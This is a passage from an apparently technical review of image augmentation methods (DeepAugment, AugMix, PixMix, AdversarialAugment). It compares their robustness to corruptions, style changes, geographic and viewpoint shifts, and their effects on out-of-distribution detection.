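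The other two tests measure transfer between styles. PACS contains photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches of subjects such as dogs and elephants. OfficeHome contains art, clip art, product pictures and ordinary photographs of everyday objects. In the standard procedure, researchers train a classifier on three of the four styles, test it on the fourth, and average the accuracy over the four choices of test style. Yoo and Yoon used ResNet-50 and averaged over three runs.

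| Test | Ordinary | AugMix | RandAugment | PixMix | DeepAugment | StyleAug |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C, error | 30.5% | 15.2% | 19.7% | 10.6% | 31.9% | 30.5% |
| CIFAR-100-C, error | 59.1% | 42.6% | 46.6% | 35.1% | 62.3% | 70.9% |
| tinyImageNet-C, error | 74.6% | 63.5% | 67.0% | 61.5% | 62.5% | 79.3% |
| ImageNet-C, error | 69.4% | 69.3% | 66.9% | 61.5% | 56.7% | 75.5% |
| PACS, accuracy | 79.8% | 82.1% | 83.4% | 79.5% | 64.4% | 83.7% |
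| OfficeHome, accuracy | 68.2% | 68.5% | 67.4% | 63.7% | 44.7% | 64.5% |

On OfficeHome, DeepAugment costs the classifier about a third of its correct answers. No other method loses more than 4.5 points on either collection.

Accuracy on clean pictures also varies a great deal:

| Clean pictures | Ordinary | AugMix | DeepAugment | StyleAug |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 69.5% | 69.3% | 65.1% | 54.4% |
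| tinyImageNet | 64.7% | 65.1% | 69.5% | 50.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 90.3% | 95.6% | 80.9% | 90.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 64.8% | 70.4% | 49.3% | 38.8% |

On CIFAR-100, corruption lowers the ordinary network's accuracy by 23.9 points and the DeepAugment network's by only 11.6. The DeepAugment network has the higher error on corrupted pictures because it is already 15.6 points less accurate on uncorrupted ones. Its smaller drop doesn't prove that it is more robust, since a worse classifier has less accuracy to lose. But the main problem on CIFAR seems to be that the DeepAugment network learned the uncorrupted pictures badly.

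### From nearby copies to flat minima

Yoo and Yoon's theory starts by writing an altered copy as x + δ, where x is the original picture and δ is the list of changes to its pixel values. The size of the change, ‖δ‖, is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. If the lighthouse row (0.2, 0.8, 0.8, 0.2) becomes (0.3, 0.8, 0.7, 0.2), two pixels change by 0.1 and ‖δ‖ is about 0.14. The theory requires an augmentation that can produce every sufficiently small change:

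P(x + δ | x) > 0 for every δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ γ

Here P is the probability density of the copies, and γ is the largest radius for which the statement holds. If the augmentation leaves gaps right next to the original, γ is zero.

Changing the picture can have the same effect on the output as changing the network's weights. Suppose a simple network multiplies a one-number picture x by a single weight θ. With x = 3 and θ = 2, the output is 6. Raising x by 0.3 gives 2 × 3.3 = 6.6, and raising θ by 0.2 gives the same output, 2.2 × 3 = 6.6. If 6.6 is an acceptable answer, the network tolerates both changes.

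For a real network f, Yoo and Yoon look for pairs of changes that satisfy

f(x + δ; θ) = f(x; θ + Δ)

where Δ is a change to the weights. They treat the network as linear over small distances, so they only need to know how fast its outputs change with the pixels and with the weights. The slowest rate for pixels is σₓ and the fastest rate for weights is σ_θ. Every weight change up to the size

r = γ · σₓ / σ_θ

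then has a matching picture change no larger than γ. If the network makes no errors on any copy within γ, it also makes none on the original pictures when its weights move by up to r.

A minimum with this tolerance is flat. At a sharp minimum, small changes to the weights raise the loss quickly. Yoo and Yoon prove that the sharpest perfect solution with suitable augmentation is at least as flat as the sharpest one without it. The theorem only shows that augmentation rules out the sharpest solutions, and ordinary training could also find a flat one.

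Finally, they use an earlier result on flat minima to limit the error on a new kind of picture. With probability at least 1 − η,

E_T < Ê_aug + ½ · Div(D, T) + C

C = max over k of √{[v_k · log(N / v_k) + log(M / η)] / N}, with M = ⌈diam / r⌉^p

Here E_T is the error on the new pictures, Ê_aug is the error on the augmented training pictures, and Div measures how much the two kinds of picture differ. C accounts for the limits of the training data. N is the number of training examples, p is the number of weights, and diam is the greatest distance between two allowed settings of the weights. The theory divides those settings into M small regions, and v_k measures how flexible the network is within region k. A larger γ gives a larger r, so it takes fewer regions to cover all the settings, and C becomes smaller.

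### How little the bound guarantees

Half of Div is the largest difference between the two distributions' probabilities for any set of pictures, so it lies between 0 and 1. For a shift from photographs to sketches, it is close to 1, because the set of all sketches has a probability near 0 under the first distribution and near 1 under the second. This term alone therefore raises the bound on the error rate to nearly 1, which is the highest an error rate can be.

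C is also very large in practice. On CIFAR-100, Yoo and Yoon measured σₓ as 0.20 and σ_θ as 52.56, so r is 1/263 of γ. Their CIFAR network, WideResNet-40-2, has about 2.2 million weights. If γ is 0.5 and diam is only 1, the part of C that comes from M is about 17 for 50,000 training photographs. Even if every new copy over 200 epochs counted as an independent example, this part would be about 1.2. The inequality can therefore be correct without putting a useful limit on the error of these networks, so the case for the theory depends on whether nearby copies and flat minima occur together with robustness in experiments.

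### Whether nearby copies predict the gains

Yoo and Yoon measured the share of copies within a given distance of the original. (This is not the minimal sample distance of Mintun and colleagues, which measures from an augmentation to a test corruption.) The table uses their largest cutoffs, 0.5 for CIFAR-100 and 50 for ImageNet, and gives the change in error in points:

| Augmentation | Nearby copies, CIFAR-100 | Change in error, CIFAR-100-C | Nearby copies, ImageNet | Change in error, ImageNet-C |
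|---|---|---|---|---|
| AugMix | 9.93% | −16.4 | 3.17% | −0.03 |
| RandAugment | 3.78% | −12.5 | 1.04% | −2.5 |
| PixMix | 0.12% | −23.9 | 1.69% | −7.9 |
| DeepAugment | 0.01% | +3.3 | 3.11% | −12.7 |
| StyleAug | 0.00% | +11.9 | 0.08% | +6.2 |

At first sight, the theory fits the results. The two methods with almost no nearby copies on CIFAR-100 are the two that raise the error, and DeepAugment, which has many nearby copies on ImageNet, helps there.

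However, a larger share does not reliably mean a larger gain. PixMix has the largest gain on CIFAR-100-C with a share of only 0.12%, while AugMix has the largest share on ImageNet but gains almost nothing, perhaps because it was trained too briefly there. The theory also assumes that the network makes no errors on its augmented training pictures, but a ResNet-18 with 69% accuracy on clean photographs probably makes many.

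A combination of two methods is harder for the theory to explain. DeepAugment and StyleAug each raise the error on CIFAR-100-C, and Yoo and Yoon expected little benefit from combining them, because both leave the area around the original empty. Together they had an error of 53.5%, which is 5.6 points lower than with ordinary training, and on CIFAR-10-C the error was 5.7 points lower. An augmentation can therefore help without nearby copies. The variety view would explain this more easily, since the two methods distort pictures in different ways. *How Much Data Are Augmentations Worth?* also supports that view. It found that when the test data differ from the training data, varied copies unlike the real data can be worth more than extra real pictures.

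StyleAug's result on PACS supports the same conclusion. StyleAug produces almost no copies close to the originals on CIFAR or ImageNet, yet it raises accuracy on PACS by 3.9 points, the best result of the five. It is an imperfect counterexample because Yoo and Yoon didn't measure distances on PACS and gave StyleAug extra tuning there. But since its copies are far from the originals on every other full-size dataset, there is little reason to expect them to be close on PACS.

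The distances are also doubtful. An ImageNet picture at 224×224 pixels has 49 times as many values as a CIFAR picture, so the same average change per value gives a distance √49 = 7 times as large. A distance of 0.5 on CIFAR would therefore correspond to 3.5 on ImageNet. Yoo and Yoon's cutoff of 50 is about 14 times looser than 3.5, if both datasets use the same scale for pixel values.

AugMix's distances on ImageNet also don't fit the way AugMix works. It mixes the original image into each copy with a weight that is equally likely to take any value from 0 to 1, so cutting the allowed distance by 60% should remove at most 60% of the nearby copies. On CIFAR-100, the percentage of copies that are nearby falls as expected, from 9.93% at a distance of 0.5 to 2.02% at 0.1. On ImageNet it falls from 3.17% at 50 to 0.05% at 20, when at least 1.27% should remain. The ImageNet distances probably include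 some other change, perhaps different random crops of the photograph and its copy. Such a change could hide a real difference between AugMix and DeepAugment, so it is unclear whether DeepAugment's copies are close to the originals on ImageNet.

Measuring distance also tests only half of the condition, which requires copies in every direction as well, so a method can meet the condition and fail this measurement, or the reverse. Each AugMix copy depends on a few random settings, so its copies cannot fill the space around a picture with 3,072 values. Gaussian noise does fill that space, except where pixel values are clipped, but at a strength of 0.1 its copies lie about 5.5 from a CIFAR original, and practically none would fall within 0.5.

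Direct measurements of flatness are mixed. In the version of the paper published in 2026, Yoo and Yoon use three measures, all of which are lower for flatter minima:

| Network | Tolerance of random weight changes | Average loss nearby | Worst loss nearby |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, ordinary | 181.1 | 2.37 | 42.4 |
| CIFAR-100, DeepAugment | 72.2 | 2.37 | 84.5 |
| ImageNet, ordinary | 219.2 | 8.70 | 36.8 |
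| ImageNet, AugMix | 210.6 | 8.12 | 30.7 |
| ImageNet, DeepAugment | 211.4 | 8.67 | 29.0 |

On CIFAR-100, DeepAugment has the flattest minimum of all the methods by the first measure, but the second measure shows no change and the third shows a minimum twice as sharp. On ImageNet, AugMix and DeepAugment both give slightly flatter minima than ordinary training, but only DeepAugment substantially lowers the error on corrupted pictures. Yoo and Yoon now call nearby copies "a strong but not exclusive factor" in flatness, a more cautious claim than in the 2025 version.

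### Two results for DeepAugment on CIFAR-10

Calian and colleagues compared DeepAugment with their own method, AdversarialAugment, on CIFAR-10-C and found that DeepAugment worked well. Their introduction gives its error as 8.11%, compared with 10.90% for AugMix, but their results table gives 11.94% for DeepAugment, 12.26% for AugMix and 7.99% for the two together. The 8.11% probably belongs to the combination, since it is so close to 7.99%.

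DeepAugment's lead over AugMix in the table is therefore only 0.3 points, and it comes entirely from noise, where the errors are 12.9% and 21.1%. On the other 12 corruptions, AugMix is ahead, with an average error of 10.0% against 11.7%. This is still very far from Yoo and Yoon's result:

| Training | Corrupted, Yoo and Yoon | Corrupted, Calian and colleagues | Clean, Yoo and Yoon | Clean, Calian and colleagues |
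|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 30.5% | 29.4% | 9.8% | 8.8% |
| AugMix | 15.2% | 12.3% | 4.4% | 3.9% |
| DeepAugment | 31.9% | 11.9% | 19.1% | 7.4% |

The two groups' error rates are nearly the same with ordinary training and differ by only 3 points with AugMix, but they differ by 20 points with DeepAugment.

The network is unlikely to be the reason. Calian and colleagues trained a version of ResNet-50 for 300 epochs, and Yoo and Yoon trained the much smaller WideResNet-40-2 for 200. If those differences mattered greatly, the other two rows should differ more. On the four networks Yoo and Yoon tried with CIFAR-100, DeepAugment's error on corrupted pictures stayed between 61.5% and 62.3%, which suggests that the training pictures limit how low the error can go.

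One possible cause is whether the training set included clean pictures. Like Hendrycks and colleagues, Calian and colleagues draw training examples from both clean and distorted pictures. Yoo and Yoon define their augmented training set as altered copies and don't say whether they added the originals. If they didn't, the network never trained on a clean picture, which would help explain why its error on clean pictures doubled.

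Another possible cause is image size. A blur three pixels wide covers about a tenth of the width of a CIFAR image but little more than a hundredth of the width of an ImageNet image. Calian and colleagues found that CAE, one of DeepAugment's two networks, was of little use for their own method on CIFAR-10. They suspect that it removes fine detail and so severely distorts 32×32-pixel images, even when its weights are perturbed very slightly. Enlarging the images first, as Siedel and colleagues do, should reduce the damage relative to the size of the object. Neither Yoo and Yoon nor Calian and colleagues say whether they did this.

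DeepAugment doesn't always fail on small images, since it raised clean accuracy on tinyImageNet's 64×64 images by 4.8 points. That gain would be easy to explain if Yoo and Yoon had augmented full-size photographs and then shrunk the results, but they don't describe how they made the augmented images.

The conflict probably comes from how the two groups made or used the copies, and it can't be settled without those details. Whatever the cause, it weakens the theory that DeepAugment needs nearby copies, because a large part of the evidence for that theory is the failure on CIFAR, and Calian and colleagues got a large gain on CIFAR-10 from the same two image networks.

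### The falls on PACS and OfficeHome

Image size can't explain the drops in accuracy on PACS and OfficeHome, because their images are about as large as ImageNet's. Yoo and Yoon's results also don't show that the change of style caused the drops, because they give accuracy only on the style left out of training, not on new images in the three training styles. On CIFAR-100, accuracy on clean images fell by 15.6 points with no change of style, almost the same as the 15.4-point drop on PACS. In both cases, the network may have learned the objects badly.

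The size of the fall on OfficeHome fits this. The reported accuracy is an average over four styles, so if DeepAugment had lowered accuracy on only one of them, it would have had to lower it by 4 × 23.5 = 94 points. That is hardly possible with an ordinary average of 68.2%, so the harm must extend to at least two styles, and may well include photographs.

DeepAugment's gain on ImageNet-R came from training on 1.28 million photographs plus their distorted copies. PACS and OfficeHome have only about 10,000 and 15,000 pictures, and the usual procedure starts from a network already trained on ImageNet. Yoo and Yoon then trained for 2,500 steps, half the default number. In such a short run, heavily distorted copies could spoil useful features before the network has time to learn better ones. Baek and colleagues also saw a small drop in performance on camera photographs when they used DeepAugment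 and AugMix only for fine-tuning.

PACS and OfficeHome also leave less room for improvement because their training pictures already come in three styles. Some of those pictures are sketches and cartoons, whereas DeepAugment's image networks were trained on photographs. A sketch has little besides its lines, so a distortion that only roughens a photograph might make a sketch unrecognisable.

The comparison between methods is also uneven. Yoo and Yoon chose the training settings that worked best for ordinary training, then tuned StyleAug's strength and training time but not DeepAugment's. Better settings might have reduced the fall, though only a very large effect would have removed it.

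Some other figures in the 2025 version are wrong. It lists AugMix's error as 5.0% on the CIFAR-100 version of the second corruption set by Mintun and colleagues, although the same network gets 29.6% of clean pictures wrong. Yoo and Yoon's March 2026 version corrects this to 48.4%. It also changes DeepAugment's error on tinyImageNet-C from 62.5% to 56.1% and leaves PACS and OfficeHome out of the main text.

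The drops in accuracy on the two collections are too large to be due to chance. They are a good reason to check accuracy on the training styles before using DeepAugment to fine-tune a network on a small, mixed collection, but much weaker evidence that DeepAugment makes classifiers worse at recognising art. For a network trained on ImageNet from scratch, the ImageNet-R results are more relevant, and they show a gain.

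## Shifts that do not change texture or style

Brick, glass and painted wood look much the same in France and the United States, but buildings and shop designs differ. DeepAugment's copies mostly change how surfaces look, so they may not help a classifier trained on images from one country recognize images from the other. Hendrycks and colleagues built two collections to test such changes. They also tested DeepAugment on ImageNet-A, a set of unaltered photographs that standard classifiers usually get wrong. DeepAugment helped far less on these tests than on renditions, and in one case it made performance worse.

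### StreetView StoreFronts

The first collection contains images of shop fronts that an object detector cropped from Google StreetView pictures. The classifier has to assign each image to one of 20 business types, such as bakery, bank or hotel. The labels come from Google Maps listings.

The training set has 200,000 pictures from the United States, Canada and Mexico, all from 2019 and from a new camera system. One test set matches these conditions. Four others, with about 8,000 to 10,000 pictures each, change only the camera, the year or the country:

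| Training of ResNet-50 | Ordinary error | France | 2018 | 2017 | Old camera |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 27.2% | 56.7% | 28.3% | 27.7% | 28.6% |
| AugMix | 26.6% | 55.4% | 27.7% | 26.5% | 28.0% |
| DeepAugment | 30.5% | 59.1% | 31.3% | 30.2% | 31.2% |
| Style transfer | 29.9% | 59.3% | 31.2% | 30.2% | 31.3% |
| Speckle noise | 28.5% | 57.4% | 29.5% | 29.2% | 29.5% |

Changing the camera or the year hardly affects the error, and Hendrycks and colleagues found no consistent visible sign of either change in the pictures. Testing on pictures from France roughly doubles the error. DeepAugment raises the error on every test, by 3.3 percentage points under ordinary conditions and 2.4 in France. AugMix helps a little, but its 1.3-point gain in France amounts to only about 130 pictures and comes from a single training run. For all five networks, the error is 28.6 to 29.5 points higher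 in France than under ordinary conditions. DeepAugment has the smallest gap only because its error under ordinary conditions rose the most.

Pictures from France could be difficult to classify for several reasons. *GeoNet* (2023), a study of how classifiers transfer between regions, separates changes in an object's surroundings, changes in its design, and changes in how common each class is. The last can raise the error even if every shop looks the same. If a network misclassifies 20% of bakeries and 40% of hotels, its error is 30% when the two are equally common and 35% when three quarters of the pictures show hotels. Distorting the training pictures does not address that change. Hendrycks and colleagues report one error rate for France, so nobody can tell how much each cause contributes.

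They also didn't report results for a network trained on French shop fronts, which would have shown whether the French pictures are simply harder. They didn't test larger networks or pretraining because they could keep each version of the dataset for only 30 days. The storefront results are evidence against augmentation, but they can't show whether more real pictures would do better.

### DeepFashion Remixed

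The second collection rearranges DeepFashion2, an existing set of clothing pictures, to test changes in how a photograph is taken. Its 48,000 training pictures show garments that are medium-sized in the picture, partly hidden, and seen from the side or back, without zoom. Each of the eight test sets changes one of these conditions by showing the garment smaller or larger, less or more hidden, from the front or not worn at all, or with medium or large zoom.

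A picture can contain several of the 13 types of garment, so the score is mean average precision. For each type, a program ranks the pictures by the network's confidence that they contain it. At every picture that really does, the program computes the share of correct pictures so far, then averages these shares. If the only three skirts are ranked first, second and fourth, the shares are 1, 1 and 3/4, and the average precision is 0.92. The final score is the mean over all types, multiplied by 100:

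| Network and training | Ordinary | Average of eight shifts | Small garment | Heavily hidden | Not worn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ordinary | 77.6 | 55.1 | 39.4 | 41.2 | 50.5 |
| Random Erasure | 78.9 | 56.4 | 39.9 | 42.6 | 53.4 |
| Style transfer | 80.2 | 57.1 | 37.6 | 43.2 | 58.4 |
| DeepAugment | 79.7 | 56.3 | 38.3 | 42.8 | 54.6 |
| AugMix | 80.4 | 57.3 | 39.4 | 42.8 | 57.3 |
| ImageNet-21K pretraining | 80.8 | 58.3 | 40.0 | 43.0 | 63.0 |
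| ResNet-152, ordinary | 80.0 | 57.1 | 40.0 | 42.0 | 57.7 |

DeepAugment and AugMix both raise the shifted average, but they raise the ordinary score by more. The larger ResNet-152 gives a rough estimate of how much the shifted average should rise as the ordinary score improves. It gains 2.0 points on the shifted tests and 2.4 on the ordinary test, or about 0.83 shifted points per ordinary point. At that rate, DeepAugment should reach a shifted average of 55.1 + 2.1 × 0.83 = 56.8, and AugMix should reach 57.4. They reach 56.3 and 57.3, so neither has any effective robustness here. On renditions, the same kind of estimate gave the two methods together an advantage of about 11 points.

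The results vary around this average. Almost every method helps with clothes that nobody is wearing, especially pretraining, which adds 12.5 points. DeepAugment and style transfer slightly lower the score for small garments. Random Erasure blanks out rectangles in the training pictures, which resembles hiding part of a garment more than any other method does, yet style transfer helps more with heavily hidden clothes. This is weak evidence against the resemblance view, because an arm across a shirt doesn't look much like a blank rectangle.

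These figures need some caution. The results table labels one viewpoint test "side/back", but the text describes that as the training viewpoint, so the column probably shows the frontal test. Another problem is that one test set has only 480 pictures but, if it is one of the shifted sets, still counts for an eighth of the average. It is hard to be sure which set this is because the paper lists eight sizes for nine test sets.

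The benchmark *OOD-CV* (2021) and its successor, *OOD-CV-v2* (2023), show a similar limit. They test unusual shapes, poses, textures, surroundings and weather separately. Style transfer and AugMix helped mainly with changes in appearance, while augmentation slightly lowered performance on unusual shapes and 3D poses. *OOD-CV-v2* suggests that this is because augmentation rarely changes an object's geometry. AugMix rotates and shifts images, but this can't reveal a side of the object that the photograph doesn't show, such as the front of a dress photographed from behind.

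### ImageNet-A

ImageNet-A consists of photographs chosen because a ResNet-50 misclassifies them. The aim was to remove pictures that a network can classify using a simple but unreliable cue, such as a typical background. This selection does not change the style of the pictures, and it does not systematically change the place or viewpoint.

The methods that help on ImageNet-A are quite different from those that help on renditions:

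| Network and training | Accuracy on ImageNet-A | Accuracy on renditions |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ordinary | 2.2% | 36.1% |
| DeepAugment | 3.5% | 42.2% |
| DeepAugment and AugMix | 3.9% | 46.8% |
| ImageNet-21K pretraining | 11.4% | 37.2% |
| ResNet-152, ordinary | 6.1% | 41.3% |

Pretraining on ImageNet-21K adds 9.2 points on ImageNet-A but only 1.1 on ImageNet-Renditions, while DeepAugment adds 1.3 and 6.1 respectively. A single quality called robustness can't easily explain both results.

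ImageNet-A was also built from photographs that the original ResNet-50 misclassified, which favors any network that makes different mistakes. Suppose two networks each misclassify 240 of 1,000 photographs, and 200 of those mistakes are the same. On a test made from the first network's mistakes, the first scores 0% and the second 17%, though they are equally accurate on the full set. DeepAugment's gain of 1.3 points could come entirely from such differences, and some of the gain from pretraining probably does too. It is harder to explain the effect of pretraining on a billion Instagram pictures this way, since it raised the accuracy of the larger ResNeXt-101 from 10.2% to 45.4%. DeepAugment and AugMix raised it only to 11.5%.

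### Two explanations for the missing gains

Hendrycks and colleagues offer two explanations for the storefront results. Augmentation may mainly counter texture bias, in which case it would help little when texture isn't the problem. Or existing distortions may not be varied enough to include changes such as a different architectural style.

Style transfer alters texture more directly than the other methods, yet it has the highest error in France, so texture is unlikely to be the main cause of the French errors. This result fits both explanations, because style transfer doesn't change the design of buildings either. The second explanation is also hard to refute until someone specifies which kind of variety is missing, because a lack of variety could account for almost any failure.

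*Invariant Features for Global Crop Type Classification* (2025) trained crop classifiers in one country and tested them in another. Crop calendars differ between countries, so one of its augmentations shifts the training data in time. This alone raised accuracy from 73.3% to 79.4% for classifiers trained in France and tested in the United States. The full set of augmentations helped much less for classifiers trained in the United States and tested in Australia (86.7% to 88.5%), probably because the American data already covered many climates. Augmentation can therefore help with a change of country when it imitates how the countries differ. But a shift in time is easy to imitate, and no equally simple operation turns an image of an American pharmacy into an image of a French one.

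An experiment on storefronts could separate the two explanations. One network would train on copies of the images with different paint and surface materials but the same layout, and a second on copies with different windows, signs and proportions but the same surfaces. If the second set of copies lowered the error in France by more than it lowered the ordinary error, existing distortions probably lack the right kind of variety. If neither set helped, the first explanation would become more likely, though the new copies might still imitate French design poorly. A third network, trained on real French storefronts, would show how much improvement is possible.

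### Objects that belong to no known class

In all these tests, the correct answer is one of the network's classes. In use, a network may also receive pictures of things it has no class for, and it will still give them one of its labels. Noticing such pictures is a different task from recognising a familiar object under a shift. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark for this task, points out that a blurry dog should still get the label "dog". A detector should flag a picture only if its subject is outside the network's classes.

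A simple detector flags any picture for which the network's highest class probability is below a threshold, say 0.5. Suppose the network has no class for giraffes, and its highest probability is 0.40 for an embroidered lighthouse and 0.45 for a giraffe. The detector flags both. If augmentation raises both probabilities to 0.70, the detector flags neither. The network may now label the lighthouse correctly, but it also gives the giraffe a confident wrong label. Augmentation does nothing specific to prevent this, because every altered copy still has a label from the known classes. *Position*, a critique of such detectors, argues that supervised classifiers in general have this problem. For example, a network trained only on cats and dogs may confidently label an aeroplane as one of them.

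Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026), in *One Model, Many Behaviors*, measured how training affects detection. They combined 56 ResNet-50s, all trained only on ImageNet, with 21 detectors and eight sets of unfamiliar pictures, from objects close to ImageNet's classes to handwritten digits. Their main measure, AUROC, is the probability that a detector ranks a random unfamiliar picture as more unfamiliar than a random familiar one, so guessing gives 50%. The false alarm rate is the share of familiar pictures that a detector flags when its threshold is set to catch 95% of the unfamiliar ones:

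| Training of ResNet-50 | Accuracy on ImageNet | AUROC | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 75.9% | 88.9% | 42.3% |
| AugMix | 77.6% | 89.7% | 40.8% |
| DeepAugment | 76.8% | 88.0% | 45.7% |
| DeepAugment and AugMix | 75.9% | 88.6% | 41.1% |

(The ordinary network here comes from the study's adversarial series, with the size of the adversarial changes set to zero.)

DeepAugment makes detection slightly worse on average and AugMix makes it slightly better, although both raise accuracy on ImageNet. Some modern training recipes do much more harm. The most accurate network in the study has an accuracy of 80.9% but an AUROC of only 74.3%. Krumpl and colleagues found that its recipe compresses the activations and makes the highest class scores for familiar and unfamiliar pictures overlap more. *Diagnosing Pretrained Models for Out of distribution Detection* (2025) also attributes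 weaker detection to augmentations in widely used recipes, and improves detection by correcting them.

The effect of an augmentation also depends on the detector. Krumpl and colleagues found that the particular pairing of network and detector accounts for 21% of the variation in AUROC, and the network alone for 10%. Zhang and colleagues tested DeepAugment with three detectors on ImageNet. It raised AUROC by about a point or less for unfamiliar objects that are hard to tell from ImageNet's classes. For easier ones, it raised AUROC by 1.0 point with a simple detector based on the highest probability, but lowered it by 1.6 and 1.8 points with two more sophisticated detectors that adjust the network's activations. AugMix did better than DeepAugment in all six comparisons.

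Zhang and colleagues also tested both tasks at once by counting corrupted photographs and renditions of known objects as familiar. A good detector should then accept an embroidery of a lighthouse but flag a photograph of a giraffe, because lighthouses are a known class and giraffes are not. Augmentation helped here too, but all the detectors did much worse than on the standard test.

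## Whether searched, generated or stylised images go further

DeepAugment chooses its distortions at random, which may be why it helps so little with storefronts, clothing and new materials. Most randomly distorted copies of a photograph may be too easy to teach the classifier much, and the useful ones too rare. Several later methods replace the random step. Comparing their results with DeepAugment's can suggest whether its limits come from random distortion or from altering existing photographs at all. But their developers mostly tested them on corruptions and drawings, so the comparison doesn't cover every shift on which DeepAugment failed.

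### Searching for the most harmful distortion

AdversarialAugment, by Calian and colleagues, disturbs the weights of an image-to-image network, as DeepAugment does, but it searches for the disturbance that most confuses the current classifier. Let x be a photograph with label y, φ the trained weights of the image-to-image network c, and θ the weights of the classifier f. The search looks for the change δ to the weights φ that gives

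max L(f_θ(c_{φ+δ}(x)), y), with ‖δᵢ‖ ≤ ν · ‖φᵢ‖ in every layer i

Here L is the classifier's loss, and ‖…‖ measures size as before. The limit ν is there to keep the label valid. Without it, the search could cancel the network's weights (δ = −φ) and produce a blank picture, which would raise the loss without helping the classifier recognise lighthouses. On CIFAR-10, Calian and colleagues found that ν = 0.015 gave varied pictures that still showed the object.

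Suppose the image-to-image network is a single filter (0, 1, 0), which returns every picture unchanged, and ν is 0.1. If the loss rises fastest when the left weight grows by 3 units for every 4 that the middle weight shrinks, the search ends at δ = (0.06, −0.08, 0). The lighthouse row (0.2, 0.8, 0.8, 0.2) then becomes about (0.18, 0.75, 0.78, 0.23), slightly darker and smeared to the right. A random change of the same size would usually point in another direction and raise the loss less.

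For each training photograph, the program does the following:

1. Start from a random δ within the limit.
2. Run the photograph through the disturbed network and the classifier, and work out whether raising or lowering each of the network's weights would increase the loss.
3. Move every weight one step in the harmful direction, then shrink the change in any layer that exceeds the limit.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, ten times in all on CIFAR-10 and three times on ImageNet.
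5. Make the distorted picture x̂. If it differs too much from the original on a measure of structural similarity, blend the two into x′ = (1 − γ) · x + γ · x̂, with γ just small enough to pass. Otherwise use x̂ itself as x′.
6. Train the classifier on the result by the usual rule, θ ← θ − η · ∇L(f_θ(x′), y), where η is the step size and ∇L is the direction in which the loss rises fastest.

In theory, searching for the worst distortion helps because DeepAugment trains for the average one, so distortions it rarely draws have little influence. A classifier that handles the worst distortion within the limit also handles all the others within it. Calian and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data and a perfect search, the classifier's error is at most the share of pictures too close to a class boundary plus the share of test corruptions that the image-to-image network can't produce without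 changing a label. If those shares were 5% and 20%, the bound would be 25%. Searching harder can't reduce the second share, because it depends on what the network can produce.

### What the search adds

Calian and colleagues trained ResNet-50 on ImageNet and searched over four image-to-image networks. Two were DeepAugment's EDSR and CAE. The others were a U-Net, which they had trained to fill in missing pixels, and a VQ-VAE, an autoencoder like CAE. To save computation they shrank the training pictures to 128×128 pixels, so the figures are best compared only with each other:

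| Training | mCE | Accuracy, original photographs | Accuracy, new photographs | Accuracy, renditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 82.4 | 74.9% | 63.0% | 18.0% |
| AugMix | 77.1 | 74.3% | 62.2% | 19.2% |
| DeepAugment | 73.0 | 72.3% | 60.5% | 21.7% |
| DeepAugment and AugMix | 70.1 | 71.6% | 60.1% | 22.3% |
| AdversarialAugment | 75.0 | 73.2% | 61.3% | 24.4% |
| AdversarialAugment and DeepAugment | 65.5 | 70.6% | 59.1% | 27.2% |
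| All three | 62.9 | 69.3% | 57.6% | 27.8% |

On its own, AdversarialAugment is slightly worse than DeepAugment on corruptions but better on renditions, where it gains 6.4 points compared with 3.6 for DeepAugment. The extra image-to-image networks don't fully explain the larger gain, because searching over EDSR alone gains about 5 points on renditions. Random distortion therefore seems to miss some of the possible gain on renditions.

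The result is the opposite on the new photographs by Recht and colleagues, where ordinary training has the highest accuracy. Every network in the table is between 11.5 and 12.1 points less accurate on them than on the original photographs. DeepAugment also failed to narrow this gap in earlier tests. Choosing the distortions by search doesn't narrow it either, so the randomness of DeepAugment's distortions is probably not why it failed.

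Adding the search to DeepAugment and AugMix lowers the mCE by 7.2. About 78% of the total reduction in error comes from the digital corruptions (contrast, stretching, pixelation and JPEG compression), where the average error falls from 59.1% to 44.3%. The average error falls by only 2 to 3 points on noise and blur, and not at all on weather. On CIFAR-10, adding the best version of the search to the other two methods lowers the error on corrupted pictures only from 7.99% to 7.83%.

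The search itself may not cause the gains, because AdversarialAugment also makes a new copy of each photograph every time the classifier trains on it, whereas DeepAugment reuses its saved copies. A fair control would draw a new random δ of the same size each time instead of searching for one.

The search also takes a lot of computation. With three steps on ImageNet, each photograph needs four forward and backward passes through the classifier instead of one, plus the passes through the image-to-image network. On CIFAR-10, each photograph needs eleven passes through the classifier. The program can't reuse the copies, because they depend on the classifier's weights at that moment. Each photograph also has its own disturbed network, so on ImageNet each processor handles one photograph at a time to save memory.

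The image-to-image networks are small. Calian and colleagues report that the EDSR they took from DeepAugment has 1.37 million weights, compared with 43 million for the full-size version. DeepAugment therefore probably needs far less compute than the full-size network would imply.

Most image-to-image networks are also poor at changing a picture's geometry. Calian and colleagues suggest adding a layer that rotates or stretches the whole picture, so the search could cover such changes. That might help with tilted or stretched objects, but not with a change of viewpoint.

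### Mixing in fractals and feature visualisations

A search can only use patterns that its image-to-image network can produce. In *PixMix*, Hendrycks, Zou and colleagues (2021) instead took patterns from other pictures: 14,230 fractals (patterns that repeat at smaller and smaller scales) from an art website and 4,700 feature visualisations. They argue that most augmentation lacks structure, and that noise makes a picture more random without making it more structured.

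A feature visualisation is a picture that strongly activates one unit of a trained network. A program usually makes it by starting from noise and repeatedly changing the pixels to raise that unit's activation. For the 3×3 edge filter described earlier, the patch with the highest activation is black on the left and white on the right, which gives an activation of 3 × 255 = 765. In real networks, visualisations of units in the early layers often show stripes, grids and coloured textures. Hendrycks and colleagues took their visualisations from these layers.

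PixMix leaves the photograph as it is or applies one simple operation, such as rotation. It then does zero to four rounds of mixing. In each round, it picks either an altered copy of the photograph or one of the fractals and visualisations, and combines it with the current picture by addition or multiplication. The final picture keeps the photograph's label.

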